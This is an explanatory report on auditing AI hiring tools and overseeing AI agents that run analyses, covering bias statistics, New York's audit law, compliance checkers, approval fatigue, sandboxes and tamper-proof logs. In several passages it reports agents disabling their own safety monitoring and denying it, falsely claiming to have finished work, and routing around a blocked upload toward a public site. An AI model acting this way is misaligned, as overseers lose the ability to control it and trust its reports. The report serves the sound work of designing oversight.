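The auditor can start with a random sample of 400 of the 7,000 rejected applications. Suppose two recruiters each read all 400 without seeing the scores, which takes each of them 20 hours, and a third settles their disagreements. If they find that 20 of the rejections (5%) were wrong, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.9% to 7.1%, or between 200 and 500 wrong rejections among the 7,000. The employer should reconsider the 20 applicants and look for what they have in common, because roughly 330 others were probably wrongly rejected too.

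The sample must include cases in which the tool was confident. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. It also acknowledges that its own experiment counted an answer as correct if it matched a label chosen by people, and that some of those labels may be wrong. The same weakness applies to any such sample.

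The auditor can also rerun applications with one detail changed. She might take 200 CVs, add a career break to each, and compare the scores. If the difference between two scores has the same standard deviation as before, about 5.7 points, the average difference over 200 pairs has a standard error of 5.7 / √200, or about 0.4 points. An average drop of 6 points would therefore be very strong evidence that the tool penalises career breaks. Both versions of each CV should go through the same model on the same day. *Beyond accuracy* repeated its unchanged runs about five months after the originals, under a model name that could by then have pointed to a newer version, so it couldn't separate the effect of its changes from that of time.

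Rerunning the tool with altered inputs tests only the changes the auditor thinks to make. If she swaps male and female names and the scores stay the same, the tool may still give lower scores to people who went to a women's college. Comparing outcomes across groups can reveal such patterns without anyone guessing the cause. The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. US federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, though this threshold is a rule of thumb and a ratio below it doesn't prove discrimination.

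### What New York's audit law produced

New York City's Local Law 144 allows employers to use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The detailed rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

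Few employers published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports nineteen in the first six months. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and had found 116 audits, in 44 reports, by early November 2024. These audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The city kept no central list, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

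An employer without an audit isn't necessarily breaking the law. New York City's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, so labelling a tool "decision support" can help them avoid the rules, as it can in Europe.

Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues found, 53% reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. A ratio that low has no automatic consequences, because the law sets no pass mark. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, notes that under the city's guidance employers don't have to act on the result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination.

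The ratios are often unreliable, since 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose 40 of 100 women advance, the best group's rate is 50%, and 20 more applicants didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the ratio would be (40 / 120) / 0.5, or 0.67 instead of 0.8. If the tool advanced all 20, it would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated these lower and upper limits for the published ratios and found that 70% could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that putting everyone with missing data in one group is an extreme assumption. When they distributed these applicants in proportion to the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

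Some audits had little connection to the employer that published them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an audit may include few or none of an employer's own applicants. Auditors can also use "test data" when there are too few real records. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, which can't show how the tool treats anyone.

For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this can't reliably detect bias. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, for a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 60 people, and 40 of them are men, women are selected at half the rate of men, a ratio of 0.5. In the recruitment example, where 30% of applicants pass, an audit at the median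 could easily miss a difference at the cut-off.

The law is also a poor guide to whether human oversight works. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law does not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process. If it covers only the tool, an employer can publish good ratios for its scores even when its recruiters discriminate or ignore the scores. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) offers a broader model that adds criteria for governance and risk assessment to the statistics.

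Enforcement may become stricter. The department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more staff, a larger budget and a new analytics division, and advises companies to make a list of their hiring tools.

### Who should do the audit, and with what access?

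An employer's own auditors can usually see the logs, run the tool and plant test cases. But Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, warn that internal audits can give false assurance, or "audit washing". Verma and colleagues add that organisations rarely share the results with outsiders. Researchers and journalists are more independent, but they often lack the data. Even if they sent an employer pairs of fictional applications and compared the replies, they couldn't tell whether the tool or a recruiter had caused any difference.

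Hiring an outside firm solves only part of the problem, because the company being audited pays the firm. Gerchick and colleagues came across an auditor that stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, and they found no published audit in which it had failed one. One person who commented publicly on New York's rules asked the city to regulate the auditors too.

The AI Act relies heavily on self-assessment. Independent organisations called notified bodies assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale, mainly in biometrics and regulated products. Under Article 43, the provider of a recruitment tool carries out this assessment itself, although Verma and colleagues include employment systems among those that notified bodies evaluate. So a buyer can't assume that anyone outside the provider has tested whether people can oversee the tool. The buyer could ask for a contractual right to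 test this, and give the job to auditors who don't report to its head of recruitment.

### What compliance checkers miss

Small companies that can't afford an auditor may turn to a free online compliance checker. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues examined 12 of them in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026). The most popular had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Ten of the 12 covered the rules on which systems are high-risk, but only five covered Article 14. None of the six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers covered it, including the European Commission's.

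This is partly because many of these checkers aim only to tell users which category their system falls into. A few questions can settle that in a simple case, whereas assessing oversight requires evidence about how people work. But a vendor that reads a report with no mention of oversight may conclude that it has nothing left to do, which Tao and colleagues call a "false sense of compliance".

The checkers also rely on the user's answers, and Tao and colleagues found none that tested whether those answers were complete or consistent. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited when using GPT-4o but classified the same system as high-risk when using GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its classification after the user objected. In reports from the eight questionnaires, an average of 65% of sentences contained words such as "may" or "likely", and the reports often did not explain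 which missing fact would settle the question.

Tao and colleagues recommend using the checkers only for initial orientation, and ask standards bodies to clarify what evidence companies should produce to show that they meet requirements such as human oversight. The share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch would be good evidence, provided the company also reports the margin of error, the kinds of error it planted, and how often its reviewers reversed correct results.

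## How can people oversee an agent that runs the whole analysis?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan a task, then carries it out by running commands, reading files and calling other programs. People can oversee an agent by limiting what it can reach, approving the few steps that matter most, and checking its finished work against records the agent can't change. Approving every step works badly because most people soon approve nearly everything.

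Suppose the employer uses an agent instead of buying a scoring tool. An analyst gives the agent the past hiring records and the 10,000 applications and asks it whom to reject. The agent decides what counts as a successful hire, cleans the data, trains several models, sets a cut-off and writes a two-page report. A recruiter using a scoring tool can compare a score of 31 with a CV, but the analyst has to judge a conclusion that rests on perhaps 40 choices, most of them in code she hasn't read. If each choice independently has a 98% chance of being sound, the chance that all 40 are sound is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%.

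The agent's choices depend on each other, which makes them harder to check. If it deletes incomplete records early in the analysis, it may remove most people with career breaks, and every later test of how the model treats them will use only a handful of cases. The analyst could check each later step, find it correct and still miss the problem. To be sure of catching it, she would have to return to the raw data and redo much of the work.

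### Why a sound report is weak evidence

Agents given the same data and question can reach very different conclusions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) traces the differences to ordinary choices, such as the regression method and the number of variables. Human analysts have the same problem. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) cites an experiment in which 73 teams tested the same hypothesis about social policy and disagreed even on the direction of the effect.

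Reading the report doesn't reveal this. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), 86% of agents' reports in one such experiment passed an independent AI review of their methods, although their conclusions varied about as much as those of human analysts. The person who gives the instructions may also influence the answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposing prior beliefs often reported opposing conclusions from the same data. An analyst who tells an agent that the hiring process is fair, and asks it to confirm this, should put little trust in the confirmation.

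Running the analysis several times helps. If ten runs each reject 7,000 applicants, and 6,500 people are on all ten lists, the other rejections depend on choices that could reasonably have been made differently, so recruiters should read those applicants' files first. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because all ten may have overlooked the same thing. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) lists 32 analytic decisions that appeared in human researchers' models but never in those of the two agents tested.

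### How long have the tasks become?

The nonprofit METR measures an AI system by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

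The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

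An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, and such a person may need days to find out which half. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks, where a test can often show whether the result works. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding what counts as a successful hire, or as fair treatment, is probably closer to designing an evaluation than to writing code, so the analyst's time is best spent on those decisions.

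Many developers already find coding agents demanding to supervise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use them. Most (83%) said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce.

### Four places to put the human

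The employer can combine the four methods below, since each misses different problems.

| Method | What the analyst does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | Approves each command before it runs | One harmful command among hundreds of routine ones |
| Approval at consequential steps | Approves the plan, the outcome to predict, the deleted records, the cut-off and any letters | A small choice that nobody listed as consequential |
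| Limits set in advance | Gives the agent a copy of the data, with no access to email or live records | A bad analysis that stays within the limits |
| Sampling of finished work | Rechecks some completed analyses in depth | Rare faults, and harm that happens before the check |

### What happens when people approve every step

Most measurements come from software development, where agents have spread fastest. Wu and colleagues cite surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller.

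Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic got better evidence from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent and one prompt in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

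An automatic filter blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the filter missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%. The gap between the filter and the testers is too large for the article's weaknesses to explain easily: Anthropic was arguing for its own filter, the testers had no project of their own to lose, and the article doesn't report how often people or the filter blocked safe commands.

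People also switch the approval prompts off. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic analysis in which new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. Some of this may be a sensible change in how they oversee the agent, since Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt it more often.

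In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate was not significantly lower among those who carefully read the agent's code (61%). It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43% among those who didn't, and the difference remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent all developers, but they give little support to the idea that awareness of a risk makes people check more carefully.

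Approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effects. An analyst who sees "run clean_data.py" can't know what she is approving. A prompt that said "delete 400 of 5,000 records, 240 of them from people with career breaks" would let her make an informed decision.

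### Choosing which steps need approval

People seem to think harder about approving a whole plan than a single action. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to object to, but the difference suggests that the analyst will oversee the agent more effectively by reviewing a plan than by clicking through 200 commands.

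It is hard to know in advance which steps will matter. In *ForkSCOPE*, researchers sorted agents' analytic choices using a fixed list. About a third of the 1,120 items they recovered were not on the list, and in one example an unlisted choice changed the conclusion. The employer can partly solve this by requiring approval based on how a step affects the data. The system around the agent could pause the run whenever a step removes more than 2% of the records or changes any group's share of them by more than a tenth, whatever the agent calls that step.

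### Limits on data and actions

Limits on what an agent can do work even when nobody is paying attention. The usual limit is a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the agent can't reach other systems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

An agent that is blocked from using one method may try another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) explains that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a user denies a request, and that they can respect every permission and still exceed the task. In one of Anthropic's own cases, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The filter blocked the attempt, but if the report had contained applicants' data, publishing it would have been a serious breach. The employer should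 therefore block all transfers of applicant data out of its systems, not just email.

Permissions can also remain in force beyond the situation they were meant for, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes, citing earlier research. If the analyst lets the agent "update applicant records" so it can correct dates, the same permission may let it change an applicant's status to "rejected".

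### Sampling, and a display that chooses what experts see

Suppose agents complete 500 analyses a year for a large employer, and ten contain a serious fault. If an expert rechecks 50 at random, there is a 35% chance that the sample will include none of the ten faulty ones. Random samples are good for estimating how common faults are, but they will miss most individual faults.

In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) propose a display that directs experts to particular outputs instead. They tried it on the Fully Automated Research System (FARS), a group of agents that come up with research projects, run the experiments and write the papers. FARS produced more than 166 papers in about 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. Pal and Mueller analysed the first 103.

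AIMC plots each paper by "impact" and novelty. Its measure of impact is a review score from PaperReview.ai, an AI reviewer. Novelty is the average of 1/frequency over the paper's keywords, so a paper whose three keywords appear 1, 4 and 20 times in the collection gets (1 + 1/4 + 1/20) / 3, or about 0.43. The medians divide the chart into four areas. AIMC forwards papers that are high on both measures for expert review, and flags novel papers with low review scores for further checking. Other views show which criticisms recur. For example, weak comparisons with existing methods and missing statistical checks were more common among papers that scored below 5.

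This display is better for finding promising research than for finding errors. If a paper on a common topic scores high despite a subtle coding mistake, it falls in the area for solid but incremental work, where an expert has little reason to look. Novelty is also relative to the system's own output, so a paper that repeats well-known human research can count as novel if no other FARS paper uses its keywords. An employer that used such a display for hiring analyses would still need to check a random sample from all four areas.

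The evaluation of AIMC was a case study. An AI scored the papers, giving about three-quarters of them between 5 and 6 and generally rating later ones higher, but Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors in the papers and in the reviews may compound. No domain experts have formally evaluated AIMC yet, so we don't know whether experts who use it find more faults than experts who spend the same time on randomly chosen papers. Planting known faults in some of the papers could fairly test this.

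### Why the agent's own account can't be the audit record

An auditor can't rely on an agent's account of its work as evidence, because that account is what she has to check. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). More ordinary inaccuracies are common. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

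The record should come from the systems around the agent, such as the program that runs its commands, the database it queries and the service that sends the letters. The agent should have no permission to edit these logs or switch them off. For the hiring analysis, an auditor might then be able to make comparisons like these:

| The agent's report | The surrounding system's record |
|---|---|
| "I cleaned the data." | A script deleted 400 of 5,000 records at 11:02 |
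| "I chose the best of three models." | 14 training runs, with test results for each |
| "I used only the hiring records." | Files opened: the hiring records and a folder of sick notes |
| "The analyst approved the cut-off." | Approval of 50 at 14:20; change to 53 at 14:31 |

When several agents share the work, the record also has to cover what they pass to each other. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call for "decision–action lineage", a chain from the source data to the final action and its effects, with an entry for each handoff. If one agent summarises CVs and another ranks the summaries, the entry keeps the text the second agent received. If seven years of an applicant's experience go missing, an auditor needs that text to tell which agent left them out.

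In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers reported logging or auditing what their agents did. A long run can produce thousands of entries, so the log needs a view that highlights deletions, denied requests and unexpected files. The log records only what the agent did, but the agent's explanation of why may still give the auditor a useful lead.

### How the legal tests apply

Article 14 of the AI Act and the test for meaningful involvement apply to agents as they do to other systems. An agent that evaluates job applicants is high-risk, like any other recruitment tool. Firm limits on the agent, a few approval points and a working stop control could well satisfy Article 14, provided the overseer can see more than a two-page report.

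An automatic filter can reduce risk, but it can't be the human oversight that Article 14 requires. A vendor that replaced its filter with manual prompts to comply would probably make its product more dangerous. It makes more sense to let the filter screen commands and have people decide on the data, the goal and the cut-off.

If the analyst uses a general coding agent to build a scoring model and the employer puts that model into service under its own name, the employer also has the provider's design duties.

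Under data protection law, the analyst's approvals count for very little, because they concern the analysis rather than individual applicants. Knights' *What new ICO and CMA guidance means for the future* applies the ICO's usual test for solely automated decisions to agents. If the analyst approves the plan, the model and the cut-off, and the agent then rejects 7,000 people, every one of those decisions is solely automated, regardless of how many prompts she answered.

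Having a recruiter read every file on the agent's list may not be enough either. Suppose the agent discarded 300 applications as "incomplete" while cleaning the data. Those applicants never reached the list, so no person considered them. The employer should compare the number of applications received with the number the recruiter saw.

### The Information Commissioner's call for evidence

The ICO's call for evidence on agents ran from 8 October to 20 November 2026. The 37-page document covers data security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose limitation, and the lawful basis for using data (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The call creates no new duties, but the ICO will use the answers to inform its guidance and its statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

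In a later article, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026), Rijo counted 30 requests for evidence, eight of them on transparency and five on automated decisions. The ICO asks how organisations keep tamper-evident logs that record an agent's identity alongside its actions, and how logging can support lawful decisions made in several stages. The request about multi-stage decisions covers cases like the 300 discarded applications. The ICO also asks about audit trails and summaries that show what an agent did and with whose data. A summary written by the agent itself would be of limited use as evidence.

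Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a November report by the ICO on online advertising, adds that an organisation can't transfer its responsibility by having an agent do the work. In the same report, the ICO expects organisations to have evidence of their suppliers' controls and not to rely on labels or contractual assurances alone. If the ICO takes the same view of recruitment, an employer will need evidence to support a vendor's promise that a human is always in control.
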